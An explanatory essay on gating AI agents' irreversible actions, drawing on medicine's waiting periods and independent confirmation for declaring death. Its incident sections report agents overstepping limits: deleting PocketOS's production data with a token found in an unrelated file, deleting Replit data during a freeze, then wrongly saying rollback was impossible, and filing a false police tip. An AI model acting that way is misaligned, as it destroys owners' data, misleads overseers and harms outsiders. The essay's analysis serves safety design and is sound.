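# Waiting periods and independent confirmation before AI agents take irreversible actions: what medicine's rules for declaring death can teach

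## Why compare an agent's deletion with a declaration of death?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling other software. A chatbot asked how to clear out an old database replies with instructions, which the person may follow or ignore, but an agent with the right access can clear it out itself. Each request an agent sends to outside software is a tool call, such as "read this file", "send this email" or "delete this volume" (a volume is a storage disk rented from a hosting company). The receiving software usually acts on a tool call at once, just as it would if the request came from a person or a script.

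Some tool calls have irreversible effects. One defence is a gate, a mechanism that holds an action until a condition is met. The condition may be a person's approval or the end of a waiting period, which is a required interval between deciding to act and acting. Gates slow agents down, and speed is a major reason people use them.

Medicine has worked on a version of this problem for more than half a century. Declaring a patient dead allows irreversible acts, above all the removal of organs, and the people at the bedside sometimes have reason to hurry. Hospitals have rules about waiting, checking, and who may make the declaration. Whether such rules would help with AI agents depends on how agents go wrong, and the best-documented case so far is a deletion in April 2026.

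### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to take bookings, track vehicles and handle payments. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later on the social network X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane did not state the date, but implied the same one by writing on a Saturday about "yesterday afternoon" and calling 23 April the day before the incident. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than thirty hours "over the weekend", which is consistent with a failure that began on Friday afternoon.

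The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the system that developers keep separate from production, the live version that customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch, a login that didn't match what the system expected, and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for software, and the agent searched until it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it in a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's production database. The backups were in the same volume, so as far as Crane could tell they were gone too, and the newest copy available was three months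 old.

SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) gives a slightly different order of events, in which the agent finds the token while looking for a fix. Crane's order is more worrying because in it the agent chose to delete before it had any means of doing so, then went and found the means.

Many retellings add that the agent broke a rule against destructive commands, which is roughly right. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a long confession quoting an instruction that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover databases. In its confession, the agent extended the rule to them on the ground that deleting a database volume is far worse than anything the rule named. Crane adds that the project also had its own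 explicit safety rules. The confession is decent evidence of what the instructions contained, since Crane found the quoted rule consistent with Cursor's documented wording. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible account whether or not it matches the actual cause.

Railway's system checked only that the token was valid before it deleted the volume. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used the API, the channel that programs use. Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the affair, that deletions requested through the API ran immediately. Railway staff knew of the difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer who had lost a volume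 on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, that deletion through the API was permanent and had no grace period.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token could in effect do everything. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but this one had the broadest scope available, and the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. By either account, a token made for managing domain names could destroy a company's data.

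On the Saturday, customers were arriving at rental counters to collect cars that the restored system had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Then, in a message dated Monday 27 April that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had been in touch and the company had recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" offsite against events such as fire or hardware failure, but does not quite say that the restored data came from them. SecureWorld says it did, and that the restoration took about an hour. Abdelwahab also reports that the deletion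 had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the interface, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's belief that they were gone.

Within the week, Railway extended the 48-hour window to its API. The change is a soft delete, in which the system marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time. Railway gave the incident as its reason in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), its product notice of 1 May.

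### Replit, and a false tip to the police

In a similar, earlier case in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work, but he tried and recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive responded with an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

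In both cases somebody wrongly believed for a while that the data was gone for good. At Replit the agent itself made this mistake, which matters for any scheme that relies on an agent to flag its own irreversible actions. Owners cannot count on recovering deleted data, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season, and the show cannot air.

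Lost data at least belongs to the person who ran the agent, but on 18 July 2026 an agent's action harmed someone else. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the form, saying it might have information about a murder listed there. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They hadn't known about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

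The practical harm was small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notice, describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact and ranks them well below the security incidents the company had disclosed over the summer. But a filter at the receiving end, which Anthropic did not control, kept a false lead from reaching homicide detectives. Anthropic could not have restored anything from a backup either, because once a message is in another organisation's records, its sender can only write again and apologise.

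### Two ways of declaring death

For most of history, death meant that heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Doctors still declare most deaths on that basis, using what are now called circulatory criteria. These require the loss of heartbeat and breathing to be permanent, meaning that they will not return by themselves and nobody will try to restore them.

By the middle of the twentieth century, mechanical ventilators could keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had been destroyed, and the heart, which can beat without the brain, could continue for days. Doctors therefore developed neurologic criteria for declaring death from the permanent loss of brain function, commonly called "brain death". The patient is still warm and has a pulse, and the chest rises and falls with the ventilator. Doctors look for any sign of consciousness, test the reflexes that run through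 the brainstem, and check whether the patient tries to breathe without the machine. Heavy sedation or deep cold can produce many of the same findings in a patient whose brain may yet recover, so even a careful doctor can mistake such a patient for dead.

Organ donation adds time pressure to the declaration of death. Surgeons may take vital organs such as the heart only from someone who is already dead, yet an organ begins to deteriorate as soon as it loses its supply of oxygenated blood. When doctors declare death by circulatory criteria, that supply has already stopped, and each further minute at body temperature makes a liver or kidney less likely to work in the recipient. When they declare death by neurologic criteria, the ventilator and the beating heart keep the organs supplied, and the pressure builds over hours and days as the body grows unstable and people elsewhere wait for a transplant.

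Against error under this pressure, medicine has three safeguards:

- An observation period is a waiting period before the declaration, long enough for any returning function to show itself.
- Independent confirmation is a check, by examination or by a further test, whose errors are not tied to those of the first judge.
- Separation of interests is a rule that whoever clears the irreversible act must not gain from its going ahead, so the doctors who declare death take no part in the transplant.

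### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Declaring a patient dead injures nobody. The irreversible step comes afterwards, when surgeons begin operating or staff switch off the ventilator. The declaration therefore corresponds most closely to the clearance that lets an agent's deletion go ahead, and the surgery corresponds to the deletion itself. At PocketOS there was almost no clearance. One agent judged that the volume was expendable and deleted it in the same stretch of work, as if the operating surgeon had also declared the patient dead.

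The two situations have much in common. In both, a serious mistake may be impossible to reverse. Someone wants the act done soon, either because a donor kidney is deteriorating or because they bought the agent to get work done quickly. And whoever makes the judgment may be wrong without realizing it. A doctor can mistake deep sedation for brain death. The PocketOS agent, by its own later account, assumed without checking that a deletion made while working in staging would affect only staging.

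A gate in front of such an act can fail in two ways. A false clearance lets a mistaken action through, as when doctors declare a living patient dead. A false block stops or delays a sound action, as when doctors wait to declare death in a patient who has in fact died and the organs spoil. Making a gate stricter usually reduces false clearances but increases false blocks. Anthropic responded to its October findings with a strict gate, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents evaluations from filing false police tips, but also from doing anything useful on the live web.

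The differences are large, and the most obvious is in numbers. Even a big hospital declares only a handful of deaths on an ordinary day, and everyone present knows that each decision is grave. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single job, nearly all of them harmless, and there may be nothing to mark the one that matters. Abdelwahab observes that an agent can call a destructive function without recognising that a whole business depends on what the function affects. Medicine's safeguards could work on an agent only if something first identified the calls that need them.

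The two also differ in speed. The hospital's waits run from minutes to hours, which gives people time to look again. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In September 2026, another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). No person watching a screen steps in that fast, so any pause has to be built into the system before the agent starts.

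The last difference is that engineers can prepare for a wrong decision by keeping a backup. Medicine has no equivalent for a patient, so it has had to put all its effort into getting the decision right. If a database's owner keeps a copy where the agent cannot reach it, a wrong deletion means a few days of repair work instead of a permanent loss. Backups only protect stored data, however, and cannot undo actions such as sending a tip to the police.

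## What makes an action irreversible?

American law and the leading American medical guideline use different words for the loss of function that counts as death. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law that every state has adopted in some form, requires "irreversible" cessation of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". It leaves the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards". In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in its guideline on neurologic criteria for death. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025) criticise this change at length in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*.

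*Donation after brain circulation determination of death* (Dalle Ave and Bernat, 2017) distinguishes irreversible from permanent loss of a function. A loss is irreversible if no available technology can restore the function, and permanent if somebody might be able to restore it but nobody will.

Suppose doctors switch off the ventilator of an intensive care patient who has refused resuscitation, and the heart stops. After five minutes it will not restart by itself, but chest compressions or a bypass machine might still get blood moving. Dalle Ave and Bernat cite studies in which some brain function returned after 20 or 30 minutes without circulation. The loss is therefore permanent, because the team will respect the refusal, but it is not yet irreversible.

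The case for "irreversible" rests on the ordinary idea that death is a condition of the body, which other people's plans cannot bring about. Suppose two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago, and a team is about to resuscitate only the second. Under the permanence standard, the first is dead and the second is alive, although their bodies may be in the same state. Critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* object that the standard describes when doctors choose to declare death, not when a person is dead. Fitzsimmons and colleagues object on legal grounds that the guideline stretches "dead" to cover patients who are only close to death, and that a professional body has no authority to rewrite a statute.

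Defenders reply that doctors have long worked this way. Outside organ donation, doctors often declare death within minutes of the last heartbeat, and Dalle Ave and Bernat argue that waiting hours for the body to stiffen would only distress the family. Defenders add that the decision not to intervene comes first and has its own reasons, such as the patient's refusal, and that after this decision the loss of circulation always destroys the brain. In *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, Parent and Turi (2020) want the law to change partly for the sake of honesty, since doctors follow a different standard from the one in the statute and seldom explain this to families. They also acknowledge a risk of circular reasoning, in which doctors call a patient dead because treatment won't help, and expect treatment not to help because the patient is dead.

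The reply works well on an ordinary ward, where nothing drastic happens to the body in the next hour. It is harder to defend in organ donation, where surgeons start within minutes, while the loss may still be reversible. Dalle Ave and Bernat accept this and set stricter conditions for donors. One is that nobody may afterwards do anything that could return blood to the brain, because restarting circulation could retroactively invalidate the declaration of death. Despite new guidelines, bioethicists still have doubts about a newer retrieval procedure that keeps blood flowing through the donor's organs, as Stein (2026) reports in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*.

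Dalle Ave and Bernat want doctors to establish irreversibility when declaring death by neurologic criteria in patients on a ventilator. They do not extend their argument to these patients because blood is still circulating and a confounder such as sedation may be hiding a brain that could recover. Yet the 2023 guideline adopted "permanent" for these same patients.

An attempt to bring the law into line with the guideline failed. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, convened a committee in 2021. One option in its 2023 draft required only "permanent" loss of function, and narrowed the brain functions that counted to consciousness, unassisted breathing and the brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that partial brain death would then count as death. A survey described by NYU Langone found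 medical organisations and patient groups split over whether hospitals should need the family's consent before stopping a ventilator. In autumn 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely because, according to Scientific American, it feared that views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a revision.

The statutes therefore still use "irreversible", but specialists in organ donation tend to prefer "permanent". Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) polled about forty experts for *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*. The experts agreed on "permanent", and the paper calls for revising laws that use "irreversible". More than four in five of the experts had published on donation or transplantation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the critics are wrong.

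### Deleted data and read messages

The same distinction applies to data. When an agent deletes a file, the contents often stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and a hosting company may hold copies that the customer cannot see. Recovery is then possible in principle, but it depends on who notices, who has access and whether anyone thinks it is worth the effort. A Railway employee had called such deletions permanent, yet the company recovered PocketOS's data after its chief executive got involved.

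Messages are different. Once somebody has read one, the disclosure is irreversible in the strict sense, however many copies the sender retracts.

In medicine, a stricter standard of irreversibility protects patients because fewer of them would be declared dead under it. In a gate for AI agents, the same standard would weaken protection. A gate that held only actions that no available means could undo would let most deletions through, since a copy might exist somewhere, even if the owner never got the data back. A safer gate would hold any action that nobody is likely to undo in practice. It would let a deletion through only after confirmation that a copy exists and that someone has the access and the motive to restore it.

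### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds something close to this test into a scheme for labelling agents' tools. Under the scheme, an action is fully restorable only if (1) there is a complete record of the earlier state, (2) whoever the agent acts for can write that state back without anyone else's help, and (3) no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because the company had to rely on Railway.

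The scheme has five classes. The examples below come from the paper's tests on Git and on SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as nothing outside has changed | Act freely | Viewing the code changes staged for the next saved version |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving that version (a Git "commit") |
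| R2, compensable | A further action that gets acceptably close, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Clearing the staged changes (a Git "reset") |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for the loss | Never act alone | Running a query that changes database records |

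Creating a table does not qualify as R1 because deleting it can leave an empty internal table. The query is R4 because the tool makes the change final before it reports back, so the change can't be rolled back. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Any call that the classifier does not recognise is also always R4.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry applies the classes to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It rates 333 as R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 as R4.

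MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and for 118 the result differed from the class in their registry. Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates into R2. If a gate required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would let through 20 tools that it would otherwise stop, and stop 41 that it would otherwise let through. Ten of the 20 have hints describing them as read-only but are classed as irreversible in the registry.

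These figures measure disagreement with the registry, whose own labels may be wrong. The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 kept their draft class and 67 moved to a higher one. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, 30 moved up. Many of the differences depended on facts outside the tool, such as whether outsiders might see the change and who would have to carry out the recovery.

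The classes also did not reduce the number of approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, their gate would have required a person's approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule based on whether a call reads or writes. But in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the gate would have stopped that action every time, while the crude rule would have stopped it in 18. The gate's entire advantage came from treating web page requests as a possible way for data to leak out.

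### When undo destroys someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after a second person had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but in all four trials it also erased the second person's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy with both later versions and kept the second person's paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

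The usual Git command for undoing a commit moves the branch back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. In the database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check comparing the two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

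Even closing a browser tab was only sometimes reversible. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests on invented files to probe particular claims, so the tests cannot show how often undo fails in real use. They do show that a label like "restorable" can stop being true. An undo that is harmless a second after the mistake may do damage an hour later, when other people have built on the changed version.

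### Magentic-UI

Labels also work poorly for tools that do many different things. Clicking a button may open a menu or pay for a flight. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that sorts actions in two stages. The developer first marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and lets "never" actions, such as scrolling a page, go ahead. A language model then judges "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button.

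The judge uses the proposed action and the history leading up to it to decide whether the action needs a person's approval. It must consider whether the action could cause changes that are irreversible or hard to undo, and whether it could affect safety, privacy or other people. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, but typing a harmless search query does not. When unsure, the judge must ask for approval.

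Instructions this cautious can be expected to block some actions unnecessarily. Twelve people tried the system on tasks that included ordering a pizza, and six thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to the cart, which is easy to reverse. Several wanted to approve payments, and two preferred getting more approval requests than strictly necessary.

### POLAR

Instead of labelling an action, a gate can look for another action that would reverse it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built such a gate for agents that handle customer service, and it checks each call that would change a record before the call runs. It depends on a set of relations between tools that a person writes by hand for each kind of business. There are five types of relation:

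- One tool exactly reverses another.
- A tool is reversible as long as some condition holds.
- One tool makes up for another at a loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- A tool uses something up for good.
- A tool has effects outside the system.

The last two types score zero. The others score up to 1, depending on how confident the author is in the relation and, for the third type, on the size of the loss. For example, the third type scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 when the confidence is 0.9 and the loss is 10%.

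POLAR works backwards from the latest proposed call, looking for a full sequence of inverse actions that the current records permit. It uses only "admissible" steps, ignoring relations that are disputed or that nobody has approved. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it cannot complete a sequence. It never carries out the inverse actions, so passing the test means only that, according to the records, the actions can be undone.

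Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and mid-sized models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The benefit was clearest in airline tasks, where the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 0.29 to 0.47. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks, and five of the six models did worse on retail tasks.

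In retail, POLAR mostly refused returns, exchanges and order cancellations because of their outside effects. Customers often want these, so many refusals were probably false blocks, though the researchers did not label individual refusals as right or wrong.

The search for an inverse may explain little of even the airline gains. In another test on one model, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact reversals. The airline set contained no exact reversals, so POLAR refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. The gain was still 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that makes many bad changes may score better just by making fewer of them. Stronger agents have more to lose from blanket refusal, so POLAR may work poorly as a veto on today's best models.

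The retail results also show that irreversibility alone is not enough reason to refuse an action. Removing a donor's heart is irreversible, but surgeons are right to do it if the donor is dead and consented. Irreversibility does justify more checking beforehand that the facts are right and that someone with authority wants the action.

### Who should do the sorting

A tool's developer knows what the code does, which is why both the MCP hints and Magentic-UI's first stage rely on developers. But a developer labels a tool once for all customers, without knowing which of them keep copies. The label may not hold for every way of using the tool. Railway's grace period, for example, covered the dashboard but not the API. Developers also have some reason to prefer labels that interrupt people less, and the MCP specification warns against relying on hints from untrusted sources.

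The operator, the person or company that puts the agent to work, is better placed to know what copies exist. Waghmare and Sufi let operators lower a tool's class to R1 if they declare what they will save, how to restore it and how long they will keep it. The original class applies unless the system confirms the save before each call. Operators cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup does not undo what someone has read. The likely mistake is to rely on a backup that nobody has tried to restore, or on one stored beside the data, as at PocketOS.

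The agent knows the most about the particular call and the task behind it, but it can either underestimate or overestimate how irreversible an action is. The PocketOS agent underestimated the reach of its deletion, and Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback. An agent that misunderstands its situation badly enough to attempt the wrong deletion will probably misjudge the consequences too, so its own rating does not count as independent confirmation.

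These weaknesses suggest a division of labour. The maker would set a cautious default, and the operator could lower it only after testing that the restore works. The agent could raise the class of a call but never lower it. It could stop and ask before an ordinary-looking click that would send a tip to the police, but it could not get a deletion past the gate because it believed the volume was only a practice copy.

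## How long do doctors wait before declaring death, and what does the wait show?

Once a gate has flagged an irreversible act, the simplest response is to delay it. Medicine relied on delay long before it had good tests for death. A slow, weak pulse is hard to feel, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries many Europeans feared being buried alive. From the 1790s, several German towns built waiting mortuaries, where attendants watched over bodies until decay began. Living people don't decay as corpses do, so waiting for decay made a mistake very unlikely, but it took days.

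Better instruments shortened the wait. A doctor with a stethoscope could learn in minutes what the mortuaries took days to establish. Shemie and Gardiner (2018), in *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, credit the French doctor Eugène Bouchut with making the profession more confident that circulation had stopped, because he urged doctors to use the stethoscope routinely. His 1849 treatise covered the signs of death and how to prevent premature burial.

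Long waits returned with the ventilator, which could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain was destroyed. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by an ad hoc committee of the Harvard Medical School, set out tests for such patients. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes and no movement, and make no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity counted as supporting evidence. Doctors then had to repeat every test at least 24 hours later and find no change. If the patient was very cold or had taken a drug such as a barbiturate, doctors had to wait until the body had warmed up or cleared the drug before making a judgment.

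The committee wanted the repeat to show that the loss was irreversible, but it offered no evidence that a day was long enough. The paper's only reference is to an address by Pope Pius XII on prolonging life.

### Waiting before the examination

American doctors now do most of their waiting before they examine the patient, so that confounders such as cold, sedatives and a recent loss of oxygen have time to pass.

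Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists the waits in the current American guideline. After the brain has lost its oxygen supply, as in a cardiac arrest, doctors should wait at least 24 hours. For children under two, the minimum is 48 hours after any acute brain injury. A patient whose temperature has fallen to 35.5°C or below should spend at least 24 hours back at 36°C or above. For other injuries the guideline gives no figure, and doctors should base the wait on how that kind of injury develops.

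The guideline says doctors "must" wait long enough to exclude recovery, but only that they "should" observe these particular minimums. The weaker word is fair, because the guideline rests on expert consensus. The American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023) attributes this to a lack of high-quality evidence.

Cold can make an examination for brain death unreliable. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* mentions several reports of children who seemed brain dead on examination but later regained normal neurological function, all after cold-water drowning accidents. Cold also slows the clearance of sedatives, so a patient may still be heavily sedated after warming up.

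For sedatives, doctors can calculate the wait. A drug's elimination half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, so the fraction left after *n* half-lives is (1/2)ⁿ. Under the guideline, doctors who cannot measure the drug's level directly should wait at least five half-lives. After five, (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of the drug is left, or about 3%.

The resulting wait varies widely from drug to drug. The table uses adult half-lives from a supplement to the guideline, the American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline* (2023). The last column shows how much of each drug would remain if doctors always waited one day.

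| Drug | Half-life | Five half-lives | Left after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midazolam, a common sedative | about 3 hours | 15 hours | 0.4% |
| Midazolam in a patient with liver impairment | about 7.5 hours | 37.5 hours | 11% |
| Pentobarbital, a barbiturate | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 47% |
| Phenobarbital, a drug for seizures | about 79 hours | 16.5 days | 81% |

In the second row's example, if a doctor overlooks the liver impairment and waits the standard 15 hours for midazolam, only two half-lives pass and a quarter of the drug remains. Old age, heart failure and obesity can each double midazolam's half-life, and patients in intensive care often have more than one of these problems.

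Even a correct calculation gives only the fraction of the drug that remains. After an overdose of ten times the usual dose, the remaining 3% is still nearly a third of a usual dose. Some drugs also break down into sedating products that leave the body more slowly. The guideline therefore recommends a blood test over the calculation wherever the laboratory can run one, and for pentobarbital it sets a limit of 5 micrograms per millilitre.

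Authorities disagree about whether a scan can replace waiting for a drug to clear. Under New York's 2011 guidelines, a scan showing no blood flow inside the skull is consistent with brain death even in a sedated patient. The World Brain Death Project, an international consensus statement from 2020, recommends a further test alongside the usual examination when doctors can't confirm that the drug has cleared. The 2023 American guideline, however, forbids doctors to use further tests instead of warming a cold patient or waiting for high levels of sedatives to fall.

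Most countries' rules are much less specific than the American ones. *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria around the world* (Lewis, Kirschen and Badenes, 2023) reports on a comparison of 78 national policies. Only 17% specified a wait after loss of oxygen, and all of those required at least 24 hours. Just two policies clearly stated how long to wait after rewarming, again at least 24 hours. Most (82%) told doctors to rule out the effects of drugs that depress the brain. About a fifth gave no minimum body temperature, and the minimums in the rest ranged from 32 to 36°C, so a patient at 33°C would be too cold to examine in some countries but not in others.

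These figures cover only written policies. Doctors in a country whose policy doesn't mention a waiting period may still wait a day out of habit or training. But a family there has no written standard to hold the hospital to, and a new doctor on a night shift has none to follow.

### Why New York dropped its six-hour interval

Until 2011, New York's guidelines recommended two examinations of the brainstem reflexes, six hours apart. The New York State Department of Health's *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death* (2011) reduced this to one examination, partly because the second caused delay. The new guidelines also moved the wait to before the examination, so doctors had to rule out recovery first.

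The department called the old six-hour wait "arbitrary". Studies had since shown that there was too little evidence to set any minimum number of hours. The new guidelines therefore based the wait on the individual patient, and in practice it was usually several hours from the onset of the injury. According to the department, waiting first gives greater assurance that the patient has little potential to improve.

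Much of the improvement comes from when the wait starts. The old six-hour interval began at the doctor's first examination, and the timing of that examination has nothing to do with how a brain recovers. A patient first examined two hours after a cardiac arrest could have the second examination just eight hours after the injury, when the brain might still be recovering. A patient first examined on the third day had to wait the same six hours, even though three days had already passed without any sign of recovery. Six hours was also a poor choice for letting sedatives wear off, since it is only two half-lives of midazolam in a patient with a healthy liver.

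The change made the wait harder to verify. Anyone can check from the notes whether six hours passed, but whether "an appropriate period" passed depends on the judgment of the doctor who is about to do the examination. The 2023 guideline partly fixes this by setting specific waiting times for loss of oxygen and for cold, where doctors have some idea of what they are waiting for.

Other places kept an interval between examinations but shortened it. According to a note in *Update of the diagnostic criteria of brain death*, a 2017 rule in Brazil allows the second examination after one hour. An hour is too short to reveal much about recovery from a brain injury, so such a short interval probably serves more to separate the two examinations than to observe the patient.

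### Waiting to see whether the heart restarts

When doctors declare death by circulatory criteria, their main worry is that a stopped heart may restart on its own, which is called autoresuscitation. In planned organ donation, the medical team withdraws life support, the circulation stops, and a hands-off period begins in which nobody may touch the patient. If the heart stays still until the period ends, doctors declare death and the surgeons can start.

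*Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death* (Kaffka genaamd Dengler, Vervoorn and colleagues, 2023) lists the hands-off periods of 21 countries. Fourteen use five minutes. The United States and Australia allow two to five minutes. Austria, Ireland and Portugal require ten, and Italy requires 20. The text gives the range as 2 to 20 minutes, although the list also has Russia at 30. Stopped hearts are presumably no more likely to restart in one country than in another, so biology can't explain the differences.

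For a long time, there was little biological evidence for how long to wait. Consensus statements in favour of this kind of donation repeatedly said that no heart had restarted by itself more than 65 seconds after circulation stopped. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on the practice, traces the claim to five studies from between 1912 and 1970, with a total of 108 patients. The researchers stated that they had kept recording the heart's electrical activity for more than two minutes after it stopped in only five patients. One of the studies described a 25-year-old woman whose heart showed no activity for two and a half minutes and then resumed at 33 beats a minute.

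The evidence had improved only slightly by 2012, when 32 specialists met in Montreal to begin work on international guidelines. Shemie, Hornby and colleagues (2014) report in *International guideline development for the determination of death* that the group estimated, by expert consensus, that the danger of the heart restarting ends somewhere between two and five minutes after it stops. The group knew of no published case of a heart restarting after a planned withdrawal of life support, but few people had looked closely. A later pilot study did find restarts, the last of them after 89 seconds.

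With so little known, a hospital in Denver shortened its wait. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* (Delmonico, 2010) describes how surgeons there transplanted hearts from three infants whose deaths doctors had declared by circulatory criteria. The team watched the first infant for three minutes after circulation stopped. On an ethics committee's recommendation, it waited only 75 seconds for the other two, ten seconds longer than the 65-second maximum cited in the consensus statements. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, had recommended five minutes.

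The neurologist James Bernat objected that doctors could establish the minimum safe wait only by observing many hundreds of patients. Doctors can learn almost nothing about the risk from three infants whose hearts did not restart. If one heart in ten restarted after 75 seconds, a team observing three patients would still see no restarts 73% of the time.

### The study of 631 deaths

Dhanani, Hornby and colleagues (2021), in *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures*, came close to what Bernat had asked for. They followed 631 adults who died in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. In every case, the family or another representative had agreed to stop life support and not attempt resuscitation.

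A catheter in an artery measured each patient's blood pressure continuously, and electrodes recorded the heart's electrical activity. The researchers aimed to keep recording for 30 minutes after the declaration of death. Staff at the bedside noted any heartbeat, breath or movement that returned. At least two reviewers who did not know the patient's history later examined each recording.

The reviewers counted a restart if the pulse had been absent for at least a minute and then at least one beat raised the pressure in the artery by 5 millimetres of mercury or more. This threshold is low, since a healthy heartbeat raises the pressure by about 40.

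Of the 480 patients with complete recordings, 67 (14%) had hearts that restarted. The longest gap before a restart was 4 minutes 20 seconds. In about half of the 67 patients, the restart was a single beat. The median length of renewed activity was 3.9 seconds, though in one case it lasted more than 13 minutes. None of the patients regained consciousness or survived.

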